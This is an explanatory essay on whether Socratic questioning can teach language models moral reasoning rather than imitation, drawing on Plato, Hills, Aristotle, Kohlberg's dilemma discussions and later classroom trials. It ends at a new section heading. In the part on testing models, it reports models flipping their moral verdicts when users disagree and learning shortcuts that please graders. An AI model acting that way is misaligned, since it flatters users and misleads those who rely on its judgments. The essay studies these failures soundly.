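# Can Socratic Questioning in Training Teach AI Moral Reasoning Rather Than Imitation?

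## What separates moral reasoning from imitation

Socratic questioning is a way of teaching in which the teacher asks for the reasons behind a student's view and tests them with further questions, without supplying the answer. It is named after Socrates, the Athenian philosopher whose conversations Plato recorded, and partly invented, in the fourth century BC. Teachers use versions of it in ethics classes. More recently, researchers have tried related methods on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In most of these experiments, the model criticises its own answer, argues with another model, or explains where a moral judgment went wrong. In few of them do researchers question a model about its moral views the way Socrates questioned people.

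Moral training is meant to give the learner more than a stock of right answers. A verdict is the final judgment in a moral case, such as "wrong" or "option A", and a learner can memorise verdicts without understanding them. Memorised verdicts are good enough for the cases they cover. But a trainee nurse who has memorised the right answers to fifty cases about adult patients won't know what to do when the patient is fifteen and her parents disagree, unless the trainee also learned why those answers were right. A chatbot in public use constantly meets unfamiliar cases like this one. The worry is that its training has produced imitation, meaning that it reproduces the verdicts or moral language of its examples without tracking what makes the verdicts right.

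### Socrates's questions

In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates meets Euthyphro, who is prosecuting his own father for murder. After a hired workman killed a slave in a drunken rage, the father tied him up, threw him into a ditch and sent to Athens to ask a religious adviser what to do. The workman died of hunger and cold before the messenger returned. Euthyphro's relatives think it impious for a son to prosecute his father. Euthyphro claims exact knowledge of such matters, so Socrates asks him what piety is ("holiness" in Harold North Fowler's 1914 translation).

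When Socrates asks what piety is, Euthyphro answers that it is what he is doing now, prosecuting a wrongdoer even if the wrongdoer is your father. Socrates doesn't dispute the example, but he complains that he asked for the feature that makes all pious acts pious. He wants to use that feature as a model for judging anything that Euthyphro or anybody else might do. With it, he could settle cases that nobody has brought up yet, as well as the one in Euthyphro's example.

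Euthyphro then offers a general definition, that the pious is what is dear to the gods. Socrates tests it against Euthyphro's own belief that the gods quarrel. The gods could settle disputes about numbers or weights by counting or weighing, so they must quarrel over right and wrong. Zeus may then love an act that Cronus hates, which would make the act both pious and impious. The two men amend the definition to "what all the gods love", and Socrates asks the dialogue's famous question: do the gods love the pious because it is pious, or is it pious because they love it? Euthyphro says they love it because it is pious. His definition then fails, because if the gods love something for its piety, their love cannot be what makes it pious.

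The same gap exists in any learner who knows exactly which acts the authorities approve of but not why they approve of them. For a language model, the authorities are the people or programs that grade its answers.

The *Euthyphro* describes a method but offers very little evidence that the method improves anyone's judgment. Every proposed definition of piety fails, and Plato gives no sign that Euthyphro sees his father's case more clearly afterwards. The method is not quite pure even here, since Socrates asks many leading questions and himself proposes amending the definition to what all the gods love.

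Plato's *Meno*, in W.R.M. Lamb's 1924 translation, discusses what reasons add to a view that is already correct. Socrates compares a man who knows the road to Larisa, a town in Thessaly, with a man who has never been there but has the right opinion about the way. Both are equally good guides, so Meno wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more. Socrates answers by comparing true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which according to legend ran away unless they were tied down. True opinions do good while they stay, he says, but they soon leave unless someone ties them down "with causal reasoning", that is, by working out why they are true.

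This has two implications for testing a learner. First, we can't tell the guides apart by watching them walk to Larisa, however often they make the trip. Second, Plato claims in the *Meno* that the advantage of reasons is that they hold a view in place, while in the *Euthyphro* their advantage is that they apply to new cases. A learner could have one of these advantages without the other.

### Understanding why a verdict is right

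The philosopher Alison Hills has given a modern account of what the rote learner lacks. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, asks why it seems odd to adopt a moral view purely because someone else holds it. Her name for a bare verdict without reasons, such as "it is wrong to eat animals", is pure moral testimony. She grants that people can gain moral knowledge from it. What they usually do not gain is moral understanding, a grasp of why the verdict is true, and she spells this grasp out as a set of abilities. Let *p* be a verdict ("Anna was wrong to read Ben's diary") and *q* the reason for it ("Ben had not agreed"). Someone who understands why *p* can, in the right circumstances:

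- follow another person's explanation of why *p*;
- explain why *p* in her own words;
- draw the conclusion *p* from *q*;
- supply *q* as the right explanation when given *p*;
- draw a new conclusion *p′* from a new reason *q′*, where both are similar to the originals but not identical;
- supply *q′* as the right explanation when given *p′*.

If the learner has met the diary case before, a good memory could produce the first four, or something very hard to tell from them, but not the last two, because they involve a new case. Hills borrows an example from Karen Jones. Peter sincerely opposes sexism, has the vocabulary to discuss it, and can spot flagrant instances. He can sometimes see a subtler one once somebody has explained the reasons, but he is bad at working out new cases by himself.

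Hills compares moral understanding to know-how, like swimming or riding a bicycle, which people acquire by practice and can rarely pass on by telling. Paulina Sliwa's *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that moral understanding just is the ability to know right from wrong, and that Hills's list is too narrow to explain why first-hand experience matters so much in achieving it. Others object that know-how is itself a kind of factual knowledge. Hills replies that even people who hold this view accept that know-how is difficult to pass on by testimony. This difficulty matters most for a teacher or a developer training a model, because it suggests that showing a learner more reasons may not be enough, and that the learner has to produce reasons and use them.

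### Habit before reasons

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that students need good habits before they can benefit from lectures on what is just. The starting point is the fact, and a person who sees it plainly enough "will not at the start need the reason as well". People become just by doing just acts, as they become builders by building. He compares those who philosophise about virtue instead of practising it to patients who listen attentively to the doctor but do nothing the doctor ordered.

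Aristotle thought virtue required more than correct behaviour. A person can write a grammatical sentence by chance or because someone prompted him, but he is a grammarian only if he writes it from his own knowledge of grammar. A just person must not only know what he is doing but also choose the act for its own sake and act from a settled character. In Aristotle's account, learners begin with imitation, and he disagrees with the Socratic approach largely about order. He would expect a course of questioning to help learners with good habits a good deal, but to do little for those with bad ones. Researchers can test this with language models because the developer decides what the model learns first.

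### How a language model learns

A language model begins by learning to predict text. Given part of a passage from an enormous quantity of writing, it assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every token, which may be only part of a word) that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that really came next gets a higher probability. The usual measure of error is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the text is "Reading her diary without asking was wrong" and the model gave "wrong" a probability of 0.2, the error on that word is about 1.61. If the adjustments raise the probability to 0.8, the error falls to about 0.22. The error on this sentence falls by the same amount whether the model learned what makes such acts wrong or learned that "wrong" often follows "without asking".

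Fine-tuning repeats this step on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as dilemmas with their correct verdicts. *MoralReason* (An and Du, 2026) points out that a model can easily be made to match such a set, because fine-tuning lets it store the right responses directly, but getting it to apply the principle behind them to unseen scenarios is harder. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and a person, a fixed rule or another language model (a judge model) scores them. The training program then makes the higher-scoring kind of answer more likely.

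Adding a justification to each training example, between the dilemma and the verdict, may well help, but a model can learn justifications by rote too. In fine-tuning, they are simply more text to predict. A model can learn that dilemmas set in hospitals go with sentences about autonomy, and dilemmas about money with sentences about fairness, just as it learned which verdicts go with which stories. Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. If the judge model gives high marks to any answer that mentions everyone affected, the model learns to mention everyone affected because that wins approval, much as Euthyphro defined piety as what the gods love.

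*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a 2026 paper in *Nature* by researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities, describes a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate reasoning without genuine understanding. One response is to grade the reasoning as well as the verdict. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (Galatolo, Rappuoli and colleagues, 2025) argues for this because a correct verdict may come from valid inference, a spurious correlation in the training data or simple pattern matching, and one cannot tell which from the verdict alone. That is true, but one cannot tell from the written reasoning either if the model has trained on similar text. A model that has learned from psychology textbooks could write in the manner of the highest stage on Kohlberg's scale of the maturity of moral reasons. The reasons a model gives for a verdict may also not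 be what produced it.

### Four tests

It is better to change the situation and watch what the learner does, most directly by presenting situations unlike those in training. Good performance there is called transfer, or "out-of-distribution generalization" in machine-learning papers. The strength of the test depends on how much the new situations differ from the old ones. An and Du define their version as the score on a set of scenarios that shares none with the training set, which rules out memorised answers. But if both sets come from one collection, with the same length of story and the same two-option format, the new scenarios may still closely resemble the old ones. Changing the subject or the format, or moving from giving advice to carrying out a task, is a harder test.

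Standard dilemmas are also poor tests of transfer because the models' training data already includes them and commentary on them. The *Nature* paper therefore calls for new cases in which guessing is likely to produce the wrong answer. One of its examples, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the University of Alabama at Birmingham's news site, involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

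In tidy cases, the writer has also already picked out the facts that matter, so the model does not have to. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) make this a central criticism in *Discerning What Matters*, and their results, summarised in the MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, support it. Models of that year did better than non-expert people on standard vignettes, but several did worse than people when the relevant facts were mixed with irrelevant ones. Few researchers test for this. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 on the moral competence of language models. All but one assessed verdicts, and 52 compared the model's judgments with a reference answer, but only 33 asked for justifications. The researchers found only one paper that gave models a raw stream of information and required them to extract the morally relevant details.

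Another test is to change one fact at a time and see whether the verdict changes only when the fact matters morally. Joshua May, a philosopher at Birmingham and co-author of the *Nature* paper, uses the example of lying to one's spouse. People usually disapprove of it but excuse it for a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Models have done rather badly when the change is morally irrelevant. In one case cited in the *Nature* paper, they gave different and even opposite answers to identical questions, depending on whether the prompt asked for a brief open-ended response or offered multiple choice. The test is limited because somebody has to decide which facts are relevant, and moral theories disagree about that. A strict enough opponent of lying would not excuse it even for a surprise party. The test is therefore most convincing where hardly anyone disputes the fact's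 relevance, or where the researchers have chosen a moral theory in advance.

Another test is to compare what a model says with what it does. If it explains that it refused to open a file because the owner had not agreed, its conduct should depend on the owner's agreement, including in tasks where nobody has mentioned ethics. But Snoswell and colleagues note that a model's ability to understand moral concepts does not predict whether it behaves accordingly.

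The remaining test is whether a model resists slanted framing. A user tells the story from his own side, or simply insists, and the researcher checks whether the model's verdict shifts in his favour. Siding with the user regardless of the merits is called sycophancy. *Google DeepMind wants to know if chatbots are just virtue signaling* (2026), an article in *MIT Technology Review*, cites studies in which models flipped their moral answers when users disagreed with them. In the terms of the *Meno*, these opinions are not tied down. But a stubborn model would also pass this test, and Socratic questioning can't teach a learner who ignores good new arguments. A fair test therefore needs one run in which the user only expresses disagreement and another in which the user adds a fact or an argument that ought to count.

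### Two models and a hundred dilemmas

Models with identical scores can rely on different features of a question. Suppose a developer writes 100 dilemmas in which one person wants to use something that belongs to another, such as a car, a diary or a set of medical results. The correct verdict is "acceptable" in the 60 dilemmas where the owner has agreed and "wrong" in the 40 where the owner has not. Each dilemma offers both verdicts as options, but the developer carelessly lists the correct one first every time. Two models train on the set until each gets all 100 right. One, the "consent model", learns to rely on whether the owner agreed, while the other, the "position model", learns to rely mostly on which option comes first.

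The developer now rewrites the 60 cases of agreement so that the owner refuses, without changing anything else, including the order of the options. All 60 verdicts should change. She then swaps the order of the options in the original 100 cases, which should not affect any of the verdicts.

| | Correct on the trained dilemmas | Verdict changes when the owner refuses | Verdict changes when the options swap places |
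|---|---|---|---|
| Consent model | 100 of 100 | 57 of 60 (95%) | 2 of 100 (2%) |
| Position model | 100 of 100 | 3 of 60 (5%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |

Subtracting the last column from the one before it gives a rough score for how well a model tells facts that matter from facts that do not. The consent model scores 93 points and the position model scores minus 85. The score is only meaningful with both edits. A model that had memorised every story with its verdict would pass the swap without changing any verdicts, but it would also ignore every refusal and so score zero. A model that changed its verdict after every edit would catch every refusal, but it would also change its verdict after every swap and so score zero too.

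If the training examples had also contained the sentence "What matters here is whether the owner agreed," both models would have learned to print it 100 times out of 100, and a reader could not have told them apart by their justifications. After the rewrite, the position model would still print the sentence in stories where the owner has said no, mostly just above the verdict "acceptable".

The consent model's score of 57 out of 60 doesn't prove that it has grasped consent either, since it may be tracking the word "agreed". The developer could test this with an owner who agreed at gunpoint, is six years old, or was unconscious but had left written permission. Each new edit rules out one shortcut but not others, so passing these tests is a matter of degree.

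### What behaviour cannot settle

All four tests concern behaviour, and none settles whether a model "really" understands anything. May distinguishes moral performance, producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. The tests are relevant to competence in this sense. May does not believe current systems have it but thinks future ones might.

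Whether understanding requires more than competence depends on whose account one accepts. Hills describes understanding largely as a set of abilities, so a model that passed every test would have a good part of it. But she also requires that the one who understands judge the verdict to be true, and whether a model judges anything is an open question. If first-hand experience matters as much as Sliwa thinks, a score on a set of dilemmas leaves out something important. Aristotle requires that the agent choose the act for its own sake, which is no easier to determine from test answers.

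Researchers who evaluate models mostly set aside the question of what, if anything, a model understands. Galatolo and colleagues argue that the validity of moral reasoning does not depend on its origin, so a system need not be an ethical agent to give sound advice. Snoswell and colleagues likewise apply moral terms to models' behaviour without making any claim about the models' moral status. This approach seems reasonable for studying training. A hospital that wants to know whether a model's advice will be sound in a case unlike its training examples needs evidence of transfer, and it can collect that evidence without first deciding whether the model understands anything.

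## Classroom discussion of moral dilemmas

In the 1960s, the American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg and his students began testing whether arguing about moral problems could change how children reason. American schools of the 1920s and 1930s had taught "character" as a list of good traits, such as honesty, loyalty and self-control. In his 1971 lecture *Indoctrination Versus Relativity in Value Education*, Kohlberg calls such a list a "bag of virtues" and traces the idea to Aristotle.

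Kohlberg complains that everybody fills the "bag of virtues" differently, and that people who agree on the names of virtues can still disagree about which conduct deserves them. The same behaviour can be called integrity or stubbornness. Student protesters of the time considered their actions courageous and idealistic, while their opponents considered them irresponsible. Children learn which behaviour gets them into trouble. When Kohlberg's son was in second grade, he explained that the bad boys in his class were the ones who got yelled at for not putting their books back. This resembles Euthyphro's definition of piety as what the gods love, except that the boy relied on a teacher's disapproval.

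Kohlberg also objected to "value clarification", a newer approach in which the teacher helps pupils notice that their values differ and goes no further. A pupil caught cheating could then reply that his own values permit it. Kohlberg wanted grounds for calling some moral reasoning better than other reasoning, without giving children a list of verdicts. He thought the order in which children's reasoning develops provided those grounds.

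### Heinz and the six stages

Kohlberg built his theory from interviews, at first with 72 Chicago boys aged 10, 13 and 16. His best-known dilemma concerns a man called Heinz, whose wife is dying of cancer. A druggist in the town has discovered a drug that might save her, and he charges $2,000 for a small dose, ten times what it costs him. Heinz can borrow only half the price. The druggist refuses to lower it or to wait for the rest, so Heinz breaks into the shop and steals the drug. Kohlberg asked his interviewees whether Heinz should have done that.

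Crain (1985) explains in the textbook chapter *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* that Kohlberg cared little whether people answered yes or no. The interviewer asked why, and then followed up with questions such as what sentence a judge should give Heinz and whether he had violated the druggist's rights. Kohlberg sorted the reasons into six stages.

| Stage | What makes an act right | A typical comment on Heinz |
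|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authorities and avoiding punishment | Stealing is bad because you'll get punished |
| 2 | Serving your own interests and making fair deals | He should save her, since she might return the favour some day |
| 3 | Having good motives and being the kind of person others expect | He was a good man for wanting to save someone he loves |
| 4 | Keeping the law and the social order | If everyone broke the law for a good reason, there would be chaos |
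| 5 | Respecting basic rights and fair procedures for changing laws | Her right to live matters more than property, though laws deserve respect |
| 6 | Following principles of justice that treat everyone impartially | Even the druggist would agree if he might turn out to be the wife |

Kohlberg believed that people everywhere pass through the stages in this order without skipping any, although many stop partway.

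The interviewer identifies a person's stage largely through follow-up questions. A child at stage 1 and an adult at stage 4 may both say that stealing is against the law. When the interviewer asks why that matters, the child can add only that thieves go to jail, while the adult explains what laws do for a society. Different answers can also belong to the same stage. In Taiwan, Kohlberg asked boys about a man who could save his starving wife only by stealing food. Many boys in one village said he should steal it because a funeral would cost a lot. In a village of the Atayal, an indigenous people, boys said he needed her to cook for him. Kohlberg put both answers at stage 2 because both groups valued the wife for the money her survival would save or the work she would do.

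The interview is therefore fairly close to Socratic questioning, and a pupil who knew only stock phrases would have trouble getting through it. But the scale favours some moral theories over others. Its top stage, stage 6, follows the philosophers Immanuel Kant and John Rawls, who put impartial principles at the centre of morality. A pupil who thinks loyalty to family outranks impartiality will tend to score lower, however carefully he argues. By the early 1980s Kohlberg had stopped scoring stage 6, because hardly anybody reasoned at that level consistently and his dilemmas couldn't distinguish it from stage 5.

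### Blatt's discussion groups

Kohlberg held that children reach a higher stage of moral reasoning only after finding their present view inadequate, not by being lectured. He called creating this dissatisfaction "the Socratic step". The teacher presents a conflict that the pupils' principles can't readily settle, then lets them argue about it with classmates who disagree.

Moshe Blatt, one of Kohlberg's students, led sixth graders (aged about 11 or 12) in 12 weekly discussions of moral dilemmas. Crain describes a typical Blatt discussion, from a Sunday school class. In the dilemma, Mr Jones needs to get his badly injured son to hospital but has no car. He asks to use a stranger's car, but the stranger has an important appointment and refuses, so Mr Jones takes the car by force. One pupil thought Mr Jones had good cause, and that the stranger could face a murder charge if the boy died. A classmate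 pointed out that the stranger had broken no law. The first pupil accepted this but still felt that the stranger had done something wrong, though he couldn't say what.

Blatt then told the pupil that the stranger's behaviour was legal but wrong by God's laws. Socratic questioning rules out supplying the answer in this way, and Crain thinks Blatt might have done better to ask another question, since the pupil was close to working out the distinction between legal and moral wrong for himself.

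Blatt was usually more restrained than this. Berkowitz's 1981 review, *A Critical Appraisal of the Educational and Psychological Perspectives on Moral Discussion*, examines the excerpts that Blatt and Kohlberg printed with their 1975 study. In them, Blatt mostly pointed out contradictions, exaggerated what pupils had said so that they would have to defend or correct it, and raised awkward considerations. The method comes close to Socratic questioning, with pupils asking a good share of the questions.

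After the 12 weeks, over half of the sixth graders had moved up a full stage. Kohlberg's lecture also reports a trial with junior high and high school pupils. The teacher had stage 2 pupils argue with stage 3 pupils and supported the stage 3 arguments, then had the stage 3 pupils argue with stage 4 pupils about a new dilemma. Over four months, 35% of the pupils moved up a stage, compared with 5% of those in the control groups.

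Later researchers found smaller gains, usually a third of a stage or less, though still larger than those of control groups. With a gain of a third of a stage, a pupil who had given only stage 3 reasons would now give stage 4 reasons about a third of the time. It is unclear whether the teacher's questions caused even this gain, because Blatt and Kohlberg found that middle-class children gained almost as much from discussions without a leader.

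### Hearing arguments one stage higher

Kohlberg's own explanation was that children advance when they hear reasoning one stage above their own. In his view, lower-stage reasoning doesn't appeal to them, and they can't follow reasoning much above their stage. Many writers on moral education therefore advised teachers to argue one stage above most of the class or to draw attention to pupils who did.

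The evidence was weaker than this advice suggested. Eliot Turiel ran the first test in 1966. In a single session, children heard moral arguments at different distances from their own stage. Those who heard arguments one stage up scored higher than the control group, but Berkowitz points out that this was mainly because the control group's scores fell while theirs held steady. Keasey found in 1973 that such arguments helped people on a test the next day, but that two weeks later they did no better than anyone else.

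James Rest, another of Kohlberg's colleagues, gave adolescents written statements from each stage and asked them to restate each one and rank them all. They typically preferred the highest stage they were shown, which in the 1973 study was stage 6, rather than the stage just above their own. Kohlberg nevertheless took the results as evidence against imitation, arguing that children responding to fine words or prestige would not pick precisely the stage just above their own. Half of Rest's subjects couldn't restate arguments even one stage above their own. Among those who already used a substantial amount of higher-stage reasoning, 84% understood statements above their main stage, compared with 30% of the others.

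Moran and Joniak showed in 1979 that people preferred lower-stage statements to higher-stage ones when the lower-stage statements had more elaborate wording. A learner would behave the same way if they had noticed that good moral reasons tend to sound sophisticated and judged reasons by how they sounded.

Teachers hardly used the technique of arguing one stage above their pupils. In the printed discussions that Berkowitz examined, the leaders asked questions and kept the group on the subject, but almost never made an argument clear enough to assign to a stage. Rest wrote in 1980 that there was no evidence that hearing arguments one stage up produced the growth. Classes with a wider mix of stages improved more, and Berkowitz still thought pupils should hear somewhat higher reasoning, but from one another.

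### Working on each other's reasons

Meanwhile, Berkowitz studied moral discussion without a teacher. *The Role of Transactive Discussion in Moral Development* (Berkowitz, 1980) describes an experiment he ran with John Gibbs and John Broughton, in which pairs of undergraduates discussed five dilemmas in 45-minute sessions with no experimenter present. The researchers interviewed every student before the series and two weeks after it, and scored the interviews from 100 (all reasons at stage 1) to 500 (all at stage 5).

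Students whose partner was about a third of a stage ahead gained about 30 points on average. The average gain was 13 points for students whose partner was two-thirds of a stage to a full stage ahead, 11 for those whose partner was at the same stage, and 7 for those who had no discussions. Only the 30-point gain was statistically significant. Berkowitz suggested that students can understand the new ideas of a slightly more advanced partner because enough of what the partner says is familiar.

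He and Gibbs read the transcripts to see what the successful pairs were doing. They called it transactive discussion, in which each speaker tests the other's reasoning, extends it or restates it to check its meaning. Saying "I understand what you mean" does not count, because the speaker hasn't shown that he does. In another non-transactive example, one student gives a reason and the other says that it's a nice way to put it. In a transactive example, a student says that Heinz is not morally wrong if he feels he is doing the right thing. His partner asks whether that would also excuse someone who thought it best to climb onto the roof of Science Hall and shoot everyone wearing a hat. The first student objects that this would be self-centred. The partner changes the example to a gunman who shoots people in red because he believes they are communists. This gunman has no selfish motive, so the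 objection no longer applies and the original claim would excuse him. Socrates tests Euthyphro's definitions in much the same way.

In the first comparison, transactive talk made up 32% of the discussion in a pair that had improved and 6% in a pair that had not. Berkowitz and Gibbs later scored six other dialogues without knowing whose they were, and correctly separated the three pairs that had changed most from the three that had changed least. Both samples were small, and the researchers had worked out what to look for by reading transcripts from the same collection. Students who were ready to change their minds may also simply have been more willing to engage with their partners.

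Later research supports part of the idea. *Improving children's collective and individual moral reasoning through small-group discussions* (Gasser, Preisig and colleagues, 2026) cites a short training experiment from 2022 by Li and Tomasello, in which children reasoned better about fair sharing both when asked to justify their views and when someone disagreed with them. It also cites a four-year study of ten-year-olds in which discussions helped when parents and friends encouraged the child's reasoning and did not criticise it. Asking for reasons may therefore matter more than the refutation Socrates is famous for.

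### What ordinary teachers achieved

Blatt was a researcher testing a theory, and schools would gain little from a method that only he could use. In *Secondary School Moral Discussion Programmes Led by Social Studies Teachers*, Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues (1977) had regular teachers use the method, varying the number of discussions and the teachers' preparation. Pupils moved up substantially in some classrooms but not in others. Improvement was more likely with more discussions, a wider range of stages in the class, and a teacher who was good at drawing out pupils' reasons. This last finding is some of the best evidence that the questioning itself helps, although teachers who question well probably do other things well too.

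Almost all of the movement was in the lower half of the scale. According to Berkowitz, only 4 of 235 junior and senior high school pupils in this research showed any stage 4 reasoning. At best, the programme was moving teenagers from reasoning about fair deals towards reasoning about good motives, which is still far from reasoning about universal principles.

Ordinary teachers reproduced Blatt's effect, a gain of about a third of a stage, but when the researchers went back a year later, none of the teachers was still holding the discussions. By 1985 Kohlberg had concluded that "while the intervention was a success, the patient died", as Lind quotes him in *How to teach moral competence*. Kohlberg had by then put much of his effort into "just communities", schools or groups within schools where pupils discuss and vote on their own rules and conflicts.

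Other researchers continued this work, mostly with a measure that was easier to administer. In Rest's Defining Issues Test, people read a dilemma and choose which considerations from a list matter most. The usual score reflects how much weight they give to considerations from stages 5 and 6. *Does Moral Education Improve Moral Judgment?* (Schläfli, Rest and Thoma, 1985) pooled 55 studies that used this test. The programmes studied lasted from a few hours to a year and included dilemma discussions, courses meant to further psychological development, and ordinary courses in social studies and the humanities.

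Dilemma discussion and the psychological programmes had modest effects. Every age group gained something, but adults of 24 and over gained more than younger people. Programmes of about 3 to 12 weeks worked best. This counts slightly against the view that pupils are slowly building a skill, since a skill should keep growing with practice. A plateau after a few weeks would make more sense if pupils were mainly learning what kinds of reasons are available, though it could equally mean that long courses are tedious.

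### The Konstanz method

Georg Lind, a psychologist at the University of Konstanz in Germany, thought Kohlberg had given up too early. He believed that the teachers stopped because they had not been properly trained, and that the lessons tried to cover too much and gave the teacher too much control. His Konstanz Method of Dilemma Discussion spends 90 minutes on one story, whereas Blatt's method covered four or five in 45 minutes. The teacher withholds his own opinion and lets participants call on one another. They vote on whether the protagonist acted rightly, debate the question, and later rank their opponents' arguments.

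Lind describes telling a class about a badly burned woman who could survive only with skin from a corpse. One student, a 50-year-old priest, said that even discussing the case was a sin. Lind said nothing, but another student asked about the priest's own mother, and the priest answered that she would never agree to be saved by sinning. The class eventually drew him into the discussion, although he never changed his verdict. Lind counts this as a success because he wants to teach the ability to speak and listen when principles conflict.

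In Lind's method, the teacher never supplies the answer, so it follows that part of the Socratic rule more strictly than Blatt's method does. But the teacher doesn't cross-examine anyone, which is the other part of the rule, so any testing of reasons comes from the other participants. Lind wants participants to put their own moral feelings into words instead of copying a teacher's model arguments, so the method does try to discourage imitation.

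In *Moral Dilemma Discussion Revisited*, Lind describes his method of dilemma discussion as more effective than Blatt's and easier to teach and apply. He puts the effect of Blatt's method at *r* = 0.40 and that of his own at 0.70 or more. If the groups are equal in size, an *r* of 0.40 means that the average participant finishes roughly 0.9 standard deviations above the average non-participant. An *r* of 0.70 means a difference of almost two standard deviations, which few teaching methods in any subject achieve. Lind also reports that the yearly gain on his own test was 6 points with Blatt's method and more than 13 with his.

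Lind devised the method, trained the teachers, and wrote the test, now called the Moral Competence Test. People taking it rate arguments for and against a protagonist's decision, and they score high if they judge the arguments by their moral quality even when the arguments go against their own opinion. Participants in a Konstanz session also rank their opponents' arguments as one of the exercises. They may well become fairer judges of arguments, which would be valuable. But because they have practised something very like the test, a gain on it is weak evidence of how they would handle a case where nobody has written out the arguments for them.

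Lind describes a study outside the classroom, published in 2014, in which Kay Hemmerling held three sessions with prison inmates. The inmates' scores rose, and misdemeanours in their department fell. This is the right kind of evidence to look for, but a fall in one department of one prison could have many causes.

### Better reasoning or better talk

Pupils can fake a good result on some of these measures more easily than on others. In Kohlberg's interview, people have to produce reasons and defend them, while in the Defining Issues Test they only have to recognise good ones. Berkowitz notes that the test places people one or two stages higher than the interview does. Hills's list of abilities includes both following someone else's explanation and giving one's own. The first is easier, and a programme could improve it without improving the second.

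In a 1983 study, the psychologist Nicholas Emler and his colleagues had students take the Defining Issues Test twice, once as themselves and once as someone with strong political views. Right-wing and moderate students scored higher when they answered as a left-wing radical would, so they could evidently recognize the high-scoring reasons without holding them. Emler concluded that the scores largely express political identity, but Rest disputed this. Even if Rest was right, a higher score after a course may mean only that the pupil has learned which reasons the teacher admires.

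Kohlberg came to believe that his first scoring manual relied too heavily on the content of people's answers and too little on their reasoning, so he and his co-workers rewrote it. According to Crain, stage 4 was dominant by the age of 16 under the old rules, but not until people were in their 20s or 30s under the new ones. The gains in Kohlberg's 1971 lecture predate the new manual, so some of them may have come from pupils who had only learned new things to say.

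It would help to know whether the pupils behaved any differently. Kohlberg thought they should, because he believed that true knowledge of justice shows itself in action. His lecture cites a study of 100 sixth graders in which 75% of those below stage 5 cheated on a test, compared with 20% of those at stages 5 and 6. But under the later scoring manual, people don't reach stage 5 until their mid-20s, so stage 5 reasoning probably doesn't explain why the second group cheated less.

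Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies of moral thought and action in 1980. As Crain summarises it, Blasi found that the two are related overall but that other things affect how closely, perhaps including how strongly a person feels the need to live up to his own views. Most such research compares people who already reason differently, so it can't show whether raising someone's stage through discussion would change what he does. To find out, researchers have to observe what people do after the discussions, as some later did by examining the meals that university students bought after a class on eating meat.

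### Philosophy for Children and a Swiss trial

Later studies of classroom discussion have been larger and better controlled, but few concern moral judgment. The best-known programme is Philosophy for Children, which the American philosopher Matthew Lipman began around 1970. Pupils read a story, choose a question that it raises and discuss it together, while the teacher asks for reasons and examples. Ordinary schooling rarely comes closer to Socratic questioning. England's Education Endowment Foundation has funded two large randomised trials of the programme. In the first, with 48 primary schools, pupils made about two months' extra progress in reading and mathematics. The second, with almost 200 schools, found no benefit for reading. Both trials were designed mainly to measure school attainment, and we cannot tell from either whether the pupils became better at judging an unfamiliar moral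 case.

Gasser and colleagues did test moral reasoning, with a different programme. They randomly assigned 41 Swiss classrooms, with 704 children aged about ten, either to their usual language lessons or to a year of small-group discussions of children's books in which a group of children leaves someone out. In the first two weeks of the programme, the children learned to ask open questions, give reasons, and build on and challenge what others said. The teachers learned to hand over control and to press for justifications. Each teacher in the programme led about nine discussions over the year.

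At the beginning, middle and end of the year, each child read a new story and wrote alone for ten minutes on what the main character should do. In one story, a boy has promised to wait at recess for a newcomer to the country, but his friends urgently want him for their football team. From the start of the year to the end, the share of children who gave no justification for their answer fell from 62% to 35% in the programme and from 60% to 50% in the control classes. The average number of moral reasons per essay, such as the newcomer's feelings or the promise, rose from 0.36 to 0.68 in the programme and from 0.40 to 0.46 in the control classes.

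These improvements are modest but real, and the children made them in writing, without prompting from a classmate or teacher. Their essays are harder to interpret. The programme did not lead them to give more reasons for the other side, such as loyalty to friends or the risk of losing them. Essays that considered both sides became more common but still made up only 11% of the total, compared with 9% in the control classes. The children may have come to care more about fairness when it conflicts with loyalty, or, as Gasser and colleagues concede, some may have realised after a year of books about exclusion that adults like to hear about fairness. The researchers had tried to prevent this by having teachers play devil's advocate whenever the children moralised too quickly.

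The control classes had no equally intensive programme, so extra attention and novelty may account for part of the difference. Nobody tested the children again after the year ended. The test stories were new, so the children couldn't have memorised verdicts for them, but each involved the same conflict as the books, between fairness to an outsider and loyalty to a group. A story about lying to a parent or dividing up money would have been a harder test of transfer.

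## University classes on the ethics of eating meat

A course can raise students' scores on a test of moral judgment without changing their behaviour. A general reason to expect this comes from the American psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who has argued since 2001 that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. If he is right, a teacher who improves students' reasons is mostly working on justifications they found after reaching their verdicts.

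In an experiment by Haidt and two colleagues, students read about an adult brother and sister who sleep together once, in secret, using two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Most students said this was wrong, and an interviewer then challenged their reasons. A student who brought up birth defects was reminded that the couple had used contraception. Many students admitted they had run out of reasons but still said it was wrong. The interviewer questioned them much as Socrates questioned Euthyphro, with little effect on their views. Critics reply that many of the students probably never believed the couple would come to no harm, in which case they had a reason all along.

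Haidt thinks people seldom reason themselves out of a moral judgment, but that someone else's argument can change their intuition about a case. So he can accept that a class changes students' minds, though he would doubt that they reached their new views by reasoning.

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared ethicists with other professors on many measures of behaviour. *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023) summarises the results. Ethicists were no more likely to give to charity, donate blood, answer students' emails or stay in touch with their mothers. They were at least as likely to steal library books, and in 1930s Germany they were no less likely to join the Nazi party. Philosophy professors were much more likely than other professors to call eating meat morally bad, but they reported eating about as much of it.

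These comparisons can't show how studying ethics affects a person, because the professors chose their own subjects. Professors may also be unlikely to change further, having already made any changes philosophy would inspire while they were undergraduates.

### A week on meat or on charity

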